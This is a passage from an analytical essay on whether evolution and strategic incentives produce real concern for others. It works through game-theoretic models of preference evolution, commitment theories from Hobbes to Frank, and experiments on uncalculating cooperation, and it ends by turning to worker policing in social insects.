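Brunero notes that Sober and Wilson believe their argument also applies to other kinds of care. The reviewer in the London Review of Books reports their conclusion in general terms, saying that selection would favour desires for the welfare of others that are based neither on expected repayment nor on a warm feeling. In *Review of Unto Others*, the psychologist Susan Blackmore regrets that they rely mainly on parental care, which seems to her the least peculiar kind of human caring and the easiest to explain by the usual evolutionary arguments.

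The argument is hard to extend beyond parents because mistakes have different consequences for other helpers. Parents seldom lose descendants by helping their child too readily. Helping one child can leave less time for another, but a desire to help that persists through disappointment serves parents well most of the time. Someone who helps unrelated partners may meet a cheat, and then it is better to stop. A readiness to give up when helping brings no return makes hedonist parents unreliable, but it protects this helper from exploitation.

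The repeated donation game, with b = 3, c = 1 and an average of ten rounds, roughly illustrates the trade-off. One helper cares about its partners whatever they do and always gives. A second cares about a partner until that partner fails to give, and then stops giving. A third calculates its own advantage and follows the same rule as the second, but it misjudges one partner in ten, at random, and never gives to that partner.

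| Helper | Payoff with a tit-for-tat partner | Payoff with a partner who always keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives | 20 | −10 |
| Gives until the partner keeps | 20 | −1 |
| Calculates, with some mistakes | 18.3 | −0.9 |

The unconditional carer does better than the calculator only if more than about 84 per cent of partners play tit for tat, while the conditional carer does better if more than about 6 per cent do. So an argument from reliability may still work for unrelated partners if the concern it supports is conditional.

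But a helper that followed the conditional carer's rule from habit or fear would do equally well. Extending Sober and Wilson's argument would require showing that terminal concern makes a helper follow the rule more reliably or with fewer resources than habit or fear does. That seems most plausible where partners need different kinds of help at different times, because a habit of sharing food doesn't help a partner who is injured.

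Piccinini and Schulz try to supply this missing step. In wolves, vervet monkeys and vampire bats, group members depend on one another but can also freeload, and membership can change. An inborn desire to help everyone in the group would invite freeloading, they argue, so these animals need a way to learn whom to help. Bonding might help them learn this by making it rewarding to be near certain companions and to help them. Other group members can add rewards, such as food or status, and punish freeloaders. As with the soldiers, the result could be a terminal desire for companions to do well.

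Such a desire would depend on social conditions that a parent's concern does not need. A child carries on the parent's line even if the parent never needs anything from it, whereas an unrelated partner that can no longer return help may contribute nothing to the helper's fitness. It is then not obvious how selection could favour continued care, although concern might persist if helpers in the past so rarely stopped needing their partners that they never evolved a way to switch it off.

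Group selection doesn't show that people have terminal concern for others, because it can produce helping through entirely egoistic motives, as Sober and Wilson themselves say in their reply to Trivers. Stich argued in his later article that even if people have such concern, there may be no purely evolutionary explanation of it. They may have acquired it with the norms of their culture, in which case the reliability of parents would do little to explain why people care for anyone else.

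## How selection acts on preferences

Sober and Wilson asked which motive would make a parent help most reliably. A newborn reacts to what its parent does without knowing why, but adults often learn what others want and treat them accordingly. Caring about others can therefore bring better treatment or invite exploitation. Economists have studied these effects with models in which selection acts on agents' preferences.

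In models of preference evolution, each agent inherits a utility function, which assigns every possible outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. When two agents meet, they play a Nash equilibrium according to their own utility functions. How common each utility function is in the next generation depends only on material payoffs, which represent numbers of offspring. Alger and Weibull (2018), in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, trace this approach to a 1992 paper by the economists Güth and Yaari. Gamba (2011), in *On the Evolution of Preferences*, describes agents as quickly adjusting their behaviour to their circumstances, while the mix of preferences in the population changes slowly over the generations.

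To test whether a utility function is stable, theorists imagine a population in which everyone has it and add a few mutants with a different one. The original function is stable if the mutants leave fewer offspring than the rest of the population while they are rare.

### What a weight on others' payoffs means

Models in which selection acts on preferences suit the question of power better than models of strategies do. Tit for tat is a rule for one repeated game and doesn't determine what the player would do in a different one. A utility function determines an agent's best choice in any game, including one where its partner can no longer retaliate. It also distinguishes an agent that shares out of fear from one that shares because it cares, since only the second puts weight on its partner's payoff.

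A positive weight describes how an agent's choices depend on what its partner gets, but it still doesn't prove that the agent has a terminal desire. Salahshour and Couzin (2025), in *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, note that organisms much simpler than humans could have such a weight through any inherited mechanism that changes how they perceive payoffs. Stich's hedonist parents, who can't give up the belief that helping brings relief, would also act as if they put weight on their child's payoff. And the payoff is a number of offspring, which is seldom what people want for their friends. The models can show when selection favours agents that help without expecting a return, but not what goes on in those agents' minds.

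### When others can see what an agent wants

Bester and Güth (1994) studied visible preferences in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*. In their game, two players each choose how much effort to make, and one player's effort can make the other's more productive. With convenient numbers, a player who puts in x while the partner puts in y gets

x(6 − x + 0.5y).

The altruists in the table count the partner's payoff one third as much as their own.

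| Pair | Efforts | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Two selfish players | 4 and 4 | 16 and 16 |
| Altruist and selfish player, who can see the altruist's concern | 4.36 and 4.09 | 16.07 and 16.74 |
| Altruist and selfish player, who takes the altruist to be selfish | 4.33 and 4 | 15.89 and 16.67 |
| Two altruists | 4.5 and 4.5 | 16.88 and 16.88 |

An altruist works harder than a selfish player would, because its effort helps the partner. If the partner knows this in advance, it also works harder, since its own effort now brings in more. The altruist gets less than its selfish partner, but it can still spread. When altruists are rare, selfish players nearly always meet each other and get 16, while an altruist gets 16.07. Once altruists are common, a selfish mutant gets 16.74 when paired with one, while two altruists paired together get 16.88 each, so the mutant dies out. Alger and Weibull stress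 that the first altruists succeed because their concern changes what selfish partners do, not because they meet other altruists.

The stable weight on the other player's payoff in this game is c/(2 − c), where c measures how much one player's effort adds to the other's return. Here c is 0.5, so the stable weight is 1/3. Two players who valued each other's payoff as much as their own would each get 18, but a mutant with a weight of 1/3 would get 18.72 when paired with one of them, and would spread. If c is zero, neither player's effort affects the other's return, and the stable weight is zero.

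If c is negative, the stable weight is also negative, so selection favours spite. Suppose two people gather berries from the same patch, and each berry one picks makes the next harder for the other to find. Someone known to enjoy the other's failure will pick more, and the other will respond by picking less. Alger and Weibull suggest that selection could therefore sustain more altruism in a population that lives by hunting big game together than in one that gathers scarce food.

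Visible aggression can also benefit the aggressor. In an example from their survey, two rivals get −1 each if both fight and 2 each if both yield. If only one fights, the fighter gets 4 and the other gets 0. Two self-interested rivals each fight two-thirds of the time and average 2/3. An agent known to always fight gets 4, because a self-interested rival yields. So visibility favours any preference that leads others to act in ways that benefit its holder, and concern for others is only one such preference.

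Selection can also favour concern limited to one's own kind. Alger and Weibull describe mutants in a prisoner's dilemma that cooperate with one another and defect against everyone else. These mutants do as well as ordinary defectors when they meet a defector, and better when they meet each other. This kind of cooperation would not help a weak outsider.

Bester and Güth's result also requires partners that adjust to what they see. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, add agents that commit to a fixed action whoever they meet. Concern for others is then no longer the only stable outcome, because a partner that never adjusts doesn't reward it. If thinking also uses resources, the winner in a single game is an agent that always makes the selfish effort without calculating. But an agent with fixed actions needs a separate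 rule for each game, whereas one utility function works in all of them. In numerical experiments with several games, utility functions that included others' payoffs evolved again once the penalty for storing separate rules was large enough. Schulz similarly argues that calculating one's own advantage takes time and attention, but here the saving comes from using one set of preferences in many situations.

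### How steady concern can produce conditional cooperation

Salahshour and Couzin modelled a prisoner's dilemma that two agents play only once, each knowing how much the other cares about its partner's payoff. An agent with weight δ, between 0 and 1, maximises

(1 − δ) × own payoff + δ × partner's payoff.

At δ = 0.2, an agent weighs its partner's payoff a quarter as much as its own. A defector gets T = 5 against a cooperator, who gets S = 0. Each agent gets P = 1 if both defect and R if both cooperate.

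Suppose R is 4.5 and the partner cooperates. An agent that cooperates too gives up 0.5 and adds 4.5 to the partner's payoff, so it cooperates if 4.5δ > 0.5(1 − δ), or δ > 0.1. If the partner defects, cooperating means giving up 1 to add 4, which requires δ > 0.2. In general, an agent cooperates with a cooperator if

δ > (T − R)/(T − S),

and with a defector if

δ > (P − S)/(T − S).

| Reward for mutual cooperation (R) | δ needed to cooperate with a cooperator | δ needed to cooperate with a defector | Agents between the two values |
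|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Cooperate only with cooperators |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | None |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | Cooperate only with defectors |

When R is 4.5, an agent with δ = 0.15 is a conditional cooperator, even though it cares about defectors exactly as much as cooperators. It defects against a defector because helping one would require twice the sacrifice of helping a cooperator and do slightly less good. An observer who saw this might wrongly conclude that the agent cooperates only to be repaid, or that cheating makes it angry.

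The simulations had 10,000 agents, all starting with δ = 0, and one newborn in a thousand got a new weight chosen at random. When R was below 4, defectors took over. Agents that cooperate only with defectors never became common. When R was above 4, cooperation evolved, but the population kept cycling, which the average payoffs at R = 4.5 explain.

| | Against an agent with δ below 0.1 | Against an agent with δ = 0.15 | Against an agent with δ above 0.2 |
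|---|---|---|---|
| **δ below 0.1** (always defects) | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| **δ = 0.15** (conditional) | 1 | 2.63 | 4.5 |
| **δ above 0.2** (always cooperates) | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Among defectors, a conditional cooperator does no worse than anyone else, and it gains when it meets another conditional cooperator. When two of them meet, each wants to match the other, and in the equilibrium the model uses, each cooperates only half the time. Agents with more concern avoid these failures to cooperate and replace the conditional cooperators. Defectors then get a payoff of 5 from every unconditional cooperator and spread until conditional cooperators recover. Selection in this model therefore never settles on a level of concern, and the agents that care most do well only while others keep defectors rare.

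In the donation game, by contrast, with b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold for helping is 1/4 whether or not the partner helps. No agent's choice depends on its partner's, so an agent known to care gets no more help in a single meeting than one known not to. Alger and Weibull report a similar general result for random meetings between agents with visible preferences. Self-interest is stable when one player's effort doesn't change what the other gains by making more effort, and altruism evolves when one player's effort increases that gain.

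### When preferences are hidden

If nobody can see what an agent wants, its concern for others can't change how they treat it. In Bester and Güth's game, an altruist whose partner thinks it is selfish gets 15.89, while selfish players get 16. Ok and Vega-Redondo showed in *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences* (2001) that self-interested preferences are stable in a wide range of environments when preferences are hidden. In the same year, Ely and Yilankaya found that, under the same condition, stable populations must behave as self-interested agents could in equilibrium. Some members might still care about others, but only in ways that don't change what they do. With Dekel, they later found that a small chance of seeing a partner's preferences wouldn't alter this result.

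These results assume a large population that meets at random, so that a rare mutant almost never meets another. They also assume that agents have correct beliefs about how others will act. Gamba drops the second assumption. In her game, the first player can stop at once, for payoffs of (1, 0) to the first and second players, or pass the turn. The second player can then stop, for (0, 2), or pass it back. The first player then chooses between (3, 1) and the more generous (2, 4). Altruists, who want the largest total, always pass and choose the generous option. Selfish players expect others to stop, so they stop at the first chance and never find out whether they were right.

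If a fraction q of the population is altruistic and players take each role equally often, altruists average 3q and selfish players 0.5 + q. Altruists therefore do better once they make up more than a quarter of the population, even though nobody can see who they are. But this advantage depends on selfish first players stopping at once, which is a mistake once altruists exceed a third of the population, because those players would do better by passing and then taking the 3. Hidden altruism of this kind would not last long among agents that experiment.

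### When like meets like

Hidden concern can evolve more robustly if agents tend to meet others of their own type. Grund, Waloszek and Helbing (2013), in *How Natural Selection Can Create Both Self- and Other-Regarding Preferences*, placed agents on a grid and had each play a prisoner's dilemma with its neighbours. Agents responded to what their neighbours had just done, without knowing how much those neighbours cared about others. Everyone began as a selfish defector, and mutations mostly reduced concern. Selfishness persisted when offspring settled in random places, but when they settled next to their parents, concern for others eventually appeared and spread within a few generations. A single unconditional cooperator born among mildly concerned neighbours could start cooperation spreading, and its offspring then surrounded it.

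Helping relatives who live nearby can lose its advantage if neighbours also compete mainly with one another, because the help creates stronger rivals (Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen, 2020, *Homo Moralis and regular altruists*). In the grid model, agents help their neighbours but compete with the whole population for the chance to reproduce.

Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, looked for the preferences that assortment would favour when nobody can see what others want. They considered almost any utility function, and the one that emerged was not altruistic in the usual sense. Let π(x, y) be an agent's material payoff from doing x when its partner does y. The agent they call "homo moralis" maximises

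(1 − κ) × π(x, y) + κ × π(x, x).

In Alger and Weibull's model, an agent's preferences have two parts. The first is ordinary self-interest. The second is what the agent would get if its partner acted the same way, which Alger and Weibull compare to Kant's rule that one should act only as one could want everyone to act. The weight on the second part, κ, is called the degree of morality and runs from 0 to 1. They found that the stable κ equals σ, the chance that a rare mutant's partner is also a mutant. For a trait that siblings inherit through a single dominant gene, σ is 1/2.

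A rare mutant that does x meets another mutant with probability σ and otherwise meets a resident, who does y. Its average payoff is (1 − σ)π(x, y) + σπ(x, x), which is what a homo moralis with κ = σ maximises. If the residents are of this type, they already do what would earn a mutant the most, so a mutant can't do better by acting differently. In the donation game, homo moralis gives if κb > c, which is Hamilton's rule with κ in place of r.

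An altruist whose weight on its partner's payoff is also κ would give under the same condition, but homo moralis has a different aim, since its utility function doesn't include the partner's actual payoff. Suppose two people see an accident, a call for help is worth 4 to each of them, and calling takes 1 from the caller. One has already called. An altruist with a weight of 1/2 doesn't call, because a second call would help nobody. A homo moralis with κ = 1/2 gets a utility of 3 from calling and 2 from not calling, because half its utility from not calling is what it would get if neither of them called. Homo moralis is closer to Batson's principlist, who acts to uphold a principle, than to someone with terminal concern for the victim or the other witness.

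Akdeniz and colleagues found a counterexample to the theorem. In their game, two players contribute effort to something they share. With σ = 1/2, homo moralis contributes an effort of 1.5 and gets a payoff of 3.75. A mutant that is indifferent between efforts of 1.45 and 1.55, and picks between them at random, gets about 3.7512 and can invade. When two such mutants meet, their efforts often differ, and in this game uneven efforts produce slightly more. Homo moralis misses this gain because it imagines a partner doing exactly what it does. The proposed repair would admit only mutants with concave utility functions at equilibrium, which rules out a preference for two separate levels of effort over everything between them.

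In a later paper, *Homo Moralis and regular altruists II* (2023), Akdeniz and colleagues accept that the theorem holds as Alger and Weibull defined its terms, with no randomising. They now object that homo moralis then counts as stable even in games that have no equilibrium, where there are no payoffs to compare. Under each fix they try, either homo moralis behaves differently from an altruist with weight σ and the altruist can invade, or every equilibrium of homo moralis is also an equilibrium among altruists. So assortment can favour putting weight on a partner's payoff even when preferences are hidden, but the theorem gives little reason to expect Kantians rather than altruists.

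It is less clear how much of human concern this explains. People are often kind to strangers, with whom σ should be close to zero, and Akdeniz and colleagues add that humans are unusually good at working out what others want. The models with hidden preferences fit both facts badly.

The theorem extends to unequal partners only if each player is equally likely to be the stronger or the weaker one. An agent deciding how the strong should treat the weak might then be the weak one itself. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that is always the stronger party, and neither does Glaucon's bargain.

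### What a shift of power changes

In Bester and Güth's model, altruists evolved because their partners responded to them. Suppose one player becomes so productive that its partner's effort no longer affects its payoff, though its own effort still helps the partner. The strong player now gets x(6 − x), and the weak one still gets y(6 − y + 0.5x).

| Strong player | Its effort | Its payoff | Weak player's payoff |
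|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 3 | 9 | 14.06 |
| Altruist with a weight of 1/3 | 3.32 | 8.90 | 14.67 |

The altruist keeps helping even when its partner's response no longer matters. It inherited its concern because that concern once brought a useful response, but nothing in its utility function refers to the response, so it has no reason to stop. The same is true of Salahshour and Couzin's conditional cooperator. If a partner too weak to do anything else cooperates, an agent with δ = 0.15 will also cooperate, while a self-interested agent will defect for the payoff of 5. But if greater power raised the payoff for defecting from 5 to 6, cooperating would require δ > 0.25, and the agent with δ = 0.15 would defect.

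Selection would act against the strong altruist's descendants if they kept meeting partners of this kind. A selfish type would leave about 1.1 per cent more offspring, enough to grow from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent in roughly 800 generations. Concern for others would decline across the population without any individual deciding to care less. Concern that evolved through assortment is less vulnerable because it never depended on the partner's response. Selection can maintain it towards a helpless partner who is likely enough to carry the same inherited preference, as a child is, but this does not protect concern for an unrelated weak partner.

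For a single long-lived agent, or in the first few generations after power shifts, existing preferences matter far more than the ones selection would eventually produce. How long this remains true depends on how preferences spread. Alger and Weibull's survey allows for cultural inheritance, in which an agent's "offspring" are those who adopt its preferences. If preferences spread this way, 800 rounds of imitation could take much less time than 800 human generations.

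## Whether real concern is the best way to be trusted

In the models with visible preferences, concern for others can spread because partners see it and respond to it. Real agents can't see one another's desires directly, but they have good reason to guess at them. For example, anyone choosing a business partner wants someone who will stay honest even when they could gain by cheating. If people tend to reveal it when they are considering cheating, the easiest way to seem trustworthy may be to be trustworthy. An agent that cared about its partners could then do better over a lifetime than one that always looked for its own advantage.

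### From Hobbes's Foole to Gauthier

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes answered an early sceptic, the "Foole", who thinks it reasonable to make agreements when they benefit him and to break them when that benefits him more. Hobbes considers a case in which the other side has already done its part, so the Foole gains nothing further from it by keeping his word. He replies that nobody can survive without allies, and that a group that knew the Foole's opinion wouldn't admit him. The Foole's safety therefore depends on the group being mistaken about him, which he can't sensibly count on.

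This gives the Foole a reason to hide his opinion, but not to keep an agreement when he is sure to get away with breaking it. It also assumes that expulsion from the group would ruin him, but an agent strong enough to live without allies could ignore the threat.

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier asked which disposition it is rational to have, rather than which act is rational on each occasion. A "straightforward maximiser" always does what benefits it most. A "constrained maximiser" cooperates with those it believes are also constrained maximisers, even when it would gain more by cheating them. Nobody would cooperate with straightforward maximisers if everyone could read dispositions perfectly, but straightforward maximisers would do better if nobody could read them. Gauthier thinks people are "translucent", meaning others can judge their dispositions better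 than by guessing but not with certainty.

The donation game with b = 3 and c = 1 shows how well people must judge. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, and m the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate. Let e be the chance that a constrained maximiser gives to a straightforward one by mistake. In all other meetings, nobody gives. Constrained maximisers then average 2rm − (1 − r)e and straightforward ones 3re, so constraint pays when

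m/e > 1 + 1/(2r).

If half the population are constrained maximisers, they must recognise each other more than twice as often as straightforward maximisers fool them. If only one in ten are, they must recognise each other more than six times as often as they are fooled. So the disposition is hard to establish where it is rare, much like tit for tat.

Derek Parfit had already objected in 1984 that an act isn't necessarily rational just because the disposition behind it is, since it can be rational to make yourself disposed to act irrationally. Once a partner has trusted the constrained maximiser and done its part, the maximiser would still gain by breaking the agreement, but Gauthier has to hold that keeping it is rational.

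Even if Gauthier is right, people can constrain themselves without caring about others. He deliberately assumes bargainers who take no interest in one another's interests, and he accepts that a morality based on mutual benefit leaves out animals and people too disabled to take part. Hume's weaker creatures would be no better off with constrained maximisers than with straightforward ones.

### Emotions as commitments

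In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank argued that people's dispositions come from their emotions. People don't usually choose them by working out which would benefit them most. Frank imagines a cook and a manager who could open a successful restaurant together. The cook could take kickbacks from suppliers and the manager could falsify the accounts, and neither would catch the other. Fear of punishment can't make this partnership work, but guilt can, because someone who would feel bad enough about cheating doesn't want to cheat.

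Guilt benefits its owner only if other people can tell who has it. Frank thinks they often can, because people have little control over many outward signs of emotion. Someone with a conscience is then accepted into profitable partnerships that exclude known opportunists, and the gains can more than make up for what they lose by not cheating.

The same argument explains vengefulness. In another of Frank's examples, a thief wants a briefcase worth $200, and the owner would lose $300 in earnings by going to court to get it back. A thief who knows that the owner will sue only if it pays can steal the briefcase safely, but he will leave it alone if the owner is known for a furious temper. Frank's theory therefore predicts emotions that make threats believable as well as promises.

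### Cooperating without looking

Critics of Frank object that someone could evolve to be in love today and defect tomorrow. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without looking*, therefore make the weaker assumption that people can't check how much helping will demand of them without others noticing. A colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper makes a better impression than one who first asks how long it is. The paper's "envelope game" models this as follows.

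1. A helper receives an envelope containing the amount it would gain by defecting in this round. The amount is usually low but occasionally high.
2. The helper decides whether to look inside.
3. The helper cooperates or defects.
4. The partner, who has seen both choices, either leaves or stays. If it stays, there is another round with probability w.

Suppose cooperation gives the helper and its partner 1 each. When the helper defects, it gets 2 in 90% of rounds and 12 in the other 10%, and the partner always loses 10. With w = 0.8, an unbroken relationship lasts five rounds on average. If the helper cooperates only when the temptation is low, its partner averages 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1 a round, which is worse than having no helper. The table gives the helper's total payoff.

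| Helper | Partner leaves if the helper looks | Partner leaves only after a defection |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates without looking | 5 | 5 |
| Looks, then always cooperates | 1 | 5 |
| Looks, then cooperates only if the temptation is low | 2.1 | 7.5 |
| Always defects | 3 | 3 |

If partners leave only after a defection, the selective helper does best. If they leave as soon as it looks, it does best not to look. Let a be what the helper gains from a round of cooperation, L and H the low and high temptations, and p the chance that the temptation is low. Not looking is an equilibrium when

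a/(1 − w) ≥ pL + (1 − p)H.

The left side is the value of the whole relationship, here 5, and the right side is the average temptation, here 3. A helper that looks at the size of the temptation and still always cooperates has to resist even the high one, which requires a/(1 − w) ≥ H. That fails here, because 5 is less than 12. So when temptations are occasionally very large, a self-interested helper may be reliable only if it doesn't know how large they are.

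The look itself doesn't harm a partner, but Hoffman and colleagues argue that if there is even a small chance that a helper will look, the partner does better by taking looks into account when deciding whether to leave. In their evolutionary simulations, not looking became stable from many starting points, provided that enough partners left when they saw a look. In this example, slightly under half would be enough. But a population in which helpers always defect and partners always leave is also stable, whatever the payoffs, so trust may never get started. *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) applies the same idea to partners who don't play repeatedly.

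### Whether people trust those who don't check

Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, looked for this behaviour in two experiments. In the first, people could find out exactly what cooperating would cost them before they decided. In the second, the researchers measured how long people spent considering the cost. In both, people were more likely to cooperate without calculating when observers could see how they had decided. Observers also trusted uncalculating cooperators more, and these cooperators proved more trustworthy.

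Engeler and Raihani (2024), in *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, repeated the first design with about 1,300 pairs of people in Britain. One member of each pair, the helper, had 10 pence and could give up some of it so that the victim of a cheat got 15. The helper knew only that this would cost between nothing and 10 pence, but could check the exact amount, which was 5. The partner then decided how much of another 10 pence to entrust to the helper. The experimenters tripled that sum, and the helper chose what share to return.

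The table covers only people who went on to help. Of these, 78 per cent checked when observers couldn't see whether they did, and 69 per cent checked when observers could.

| | Helpers who didn't check | Helpers who checked |
|---|---|---|
| Share of their money that observers entrusted to them | 63.4% | 60.6% |
| Share of the tripled sum that they returned | 48.7% | 43.5% |

Helpers who didn't check were slightly more trustworthy than those who did. Observers got back about 1.46 pence for each penny they entrusted to a helper who hadn't checked, and 1.31 pence for each penny they entrusted to one who had. The amounts observers entrusted to the two groups did not differ by a statistically significant margin, except among observers who had understood the instructions very well.

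Another replication went worse. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024) retested one finding from each of 26 papers, and 14 held up. The one from Jordan and colleagues' paper did not, according to *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, an entry in FORRT's atlas of replications. Because the project tested only one of the paper's findings, that failure doesn't overturn the whole 2016 result. But the commitment argument depends most on partners rewarding those who don't calculate, and Engeler and Raihani's evidence for that is mixed.

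### Generosity as a good bet

People are also generous when they seem to gain nothing from being trusted. *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?* gives the example of tipping a waiter in a foreign town you never plan to visit again. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that people learned or evolved not to consider whether an encounter is one-off, so that others could rely on them either way.

Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) offer a rival explanation in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity in one-shot encounters*. Their simulated agents had only imperfect cues to whether they would meet a partner again. Selection favoured generosity even when an agent judged another meeting unlikely because, as critics of strong reciprocity also argue, losing a lasting partner is a worse mistake than being generous to someone you never meet again.

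In the earlier example with a tit-for-tat partner, giving is the better choice if the chance of a ten-round relationship is above 1 in 18. Suppose half of all encounters are one-off and an agent reads the signs correctly 90 per cent of the time. When the signs point to a one-off encounter, there is still a 10 per cent chance of a ten-round relationship, which is above 1 in 18, so the agent should give. It would have to read the signs correctly more than about 94 per cent of the time before refusing became the better choice. *Why humans might help strangers* extends the argument to bystanders, since an agent can rarely be certain that nobody is watching.

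This explanation doesn't require anyone to care about others or to send a signal. An agent could work out the odds correctly and give for entirely selfish reasons. It would then stop giving once it was certain that the encounter was one-off. If selection had instead given it a general willingness to give, it might keep giving even then.

In *Intuition, deliberation, and the evolution of cooperation* (2016), Adam Bear and David Rand modelled agents that can act on intuition, which is the same in every encounter, or make the effort to deliberate. Deliberating lets an agent find out whether the encounter is one-off and adjust its choice. Selection produced only two types. One always defects on intuition. The other cooperates on intuition, but defects if it deliberates and finds that the encounter is one-off. Agents that used deliberation to overcome a selfish impulse never evolved.

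Suppose giving lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and 80 per cent of encounters are repeated. Deliberation lets the second type avoid that loss in the one-off encounters, which are a fifth of the total, so it is worth an effort of up to 0.2. If the effort required varies evenly between 0 and 1, this agent deliberates a fifth of the time and still gives in four-fifths of its one-off encounters. If the effort never exceeds 0.2, it always deliberates and never gives in one-off encounters. An agent that got better at thinking would therefore become less generous, even though what it wanted had not changed.

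It is uncertain how well this describes people. *Rethinking spontaneous giving* reports that extreme time pressure makes people more self-regarding, and notes that people may also cooperate on principle, such as the Golden Rule. Someone who gives on principle might not stop after thinking it over.

### Concern, principle or habit

Hoffman and colleagues conclude that "authentic altruism" is possible because people who attend only to the good they do for others earn more trust, which can outweigh the risk of an occasional disastrous sacrifice. But their model requires only that helpers not look at what they stand to lose, and attending only to the good of others is just one way of not looking. They also apply the model to politicians who stick to their principles, to taboos against even considering certain trades, and to anger, which they call "punishing without looking".

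Some signals of trustworthiness needn't benefit anyone. In a model from *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules*, people contribute to a group project partly to show that they are patient enough to repay trust later. None of the conditions for this signal to work depend on the project's benefit, so people could earn the same trust through a display of loyalty that required sacrifice but did no good.

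An agent that cared about its partner would ignore its own costs more readily than the partner's needs. In one version of Engeler and Raihani's experiment, helpers knew the cost and could check how much good their help would do. If trustworthy people were the ones who cared about the recipient, we might expect them to check. Those who checked returned 45.4 per cent and those who didn't returned 48.2 per cent, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. This is weak evidence, because helping always did some good and many kind people may not have needed to know how much. It does not support the idea that helpers who don't calculate are especially concerned with results.

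Strong enough terminal concern can make a helper trustworthy even when it looks at the temptation. In the envelope game, a helper that puts a weight of at least 0.47 on its partner's payoff would resist even the temptation of 12 while the relationship lasts, so its partner could safely let it look. A helper with a weight of 0.2 would give in, so it would still need to avoid looking. Selection for trustworthiness could therefore produce either strong concern or a habit of not looking, accompanied by weaker concern or none.

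### Faking

Being trustworthy is the best way to seem trustworthy only if faking is difficult. In the envelope game, a helper that could always look in secret would earn 7.5, more than the 5 that an honest helper earns. If partners notice a look with probability s, and leave when they do, the secret looker's payoff is 2.1/(1 − 0.72(1 − s)), which falls below the honest helper's 5 once partners notice about one look in five. Goodman's mimics flourished because partners could not detect them.

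In *Natural and Strategic Generosity as Signals of Trustworthiness* (Gambetta and Przepiorka, 2014), subjects chose between a generous and a mean split of some money. Some knew that the choice might later affect whether another player trusted them, and others didn't. Subjects who had been mean lied about it when they could, then betrayed the other player's trust. Generosity was most persuasive when the other player could be sure that it had happened and that the giver hadn't known it would matter. People evidently discount kindness that may be strategic, which makes trustworthiness harder to fake, but also harder for honest people to prove once they know that someone is judging them.

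An agent might also prove its concern by giving something up to help. *Cooperating to show that you care* models an agent that decides whether to help a partner, who then decides whether to trust it. If the agent has a stake in how well the partner does, it recovers part of what it gives up. Suppose helping takes 1 from the agent and gives the partner 3. An agent that gains a third of whatever its partner gains then loses nothing by helping. An agent that fakes this stake loses 1, so it won't help unless it expects to gain more than that by betraying the partner later. But a stake in the partner's success is not the same as concern, since it can disappear when circumstances change.

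Frank expected populations to contain both honest people and cheats, because checking whether a partner is honest takes effort. When nearly everyone is honest, people stop checking, and cheats can then spread until checking is worthwhile again.

### When trust is no longer needed

Power weakens the reasons for not looking. In the envelope example, not looking stops being an equilibrium if the helper's gain from each round of cooperation falls from 1 to below 0.6, or if the high temptation rises from 12 to above 32. Hoffman and colleagues similarly conclude that one tempting offer shouldn't end love, but a permanent change in someone's alternatives might, so a person may fall out of love after becoming unexpectedly successful.

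Gauthier's constrained maximiser adopts its constraint because of how others respond to it. If it could revise its own dispositions and nobody's response mattered any more, the same reasoning would lead it to drop the constraint. Frank's honest people, by contrast, can't switch off their guilt even when it is inconvenient, which is largely why others believe in it. If an agent could remove its guilt, perhaps by retraining itself, partners who knew this would have less reason to trust the agent, even while it still felt guilt.

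An agent with terminal concern for its partner has a reason to preserve that concern. It wants the partner to do well, and it can foresee that it would treat the partner worse if it stopped caring. It might still give up the concern if keeping it meant sacrificing something it wanted more.

A habit of not checking what it gains and loses by helping may also last for a while, because an agent can't discover that it no longer needs a relationship without examining it. But the habit doesn't protect the relationship once the agent learns the gains and losses some other way, such as through a rival's offer. An agent that cares can know them and still help, unless it would have to give up too much.

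## Animals when enforcement is removed

Biologists can sometimes remove an animal's power to punish its partner, or find cases where it has none, and record what the partner does. These observations show how much of the partner's cooperation depends on enforcement and how much has other causes, but they do not reveal its desires. A bee that keeps working when nothing stops it from breeding may be following a fixed response, and a fish that stops helping may have had some concern for others that something else outweighed.

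### Bees and wasps without a queen

In most ants, bees and wasps that live in colonies, workers can't mate but still have ovaries. Males hatch from unfertilised eggs, so a worker can have sons. While a honeybee colony has a queen, fewer than one worker in a thousand lays eggs, and other workers eat nearly all of them. Biologists call this "worker policing". In some species the queen eats the workers' eggs herself.

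Relatedness alone can't explain so much restraint, as Ratnieks and Wenseleers show in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond* (2008). Suppose nobody polices eggs, and a worker that lays does no other work. Let r be the relatedness among workers, e the number that lay and w the number that don't. If a worker's own son counts as 1 to her, another worker's son counts as r. In a large colony where workers produce nearly all the males, a worker that starts to lay replaces some of the other workers' sons with her own, a gain of (1 − r)/e. By not working, she costs the colony 1/w of its new males and queens, each of which counts as r, so she loses 2r/w. More workers start laying until the gain and the loss are equal, at which point the share that lay is

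(1 − r)/(1 + r).

Relatedness, r, depends on how many males the queen has mated with. Sisters with the same father are unusually closely related, because he has only one set of genes and passes all of it to each daughter.

| Queen's mates | Relatedness among workers (r) | Predicted share of workers that lay without policing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 14% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 33% |
| 10, as in the honeybee | 0.3 | 54% |

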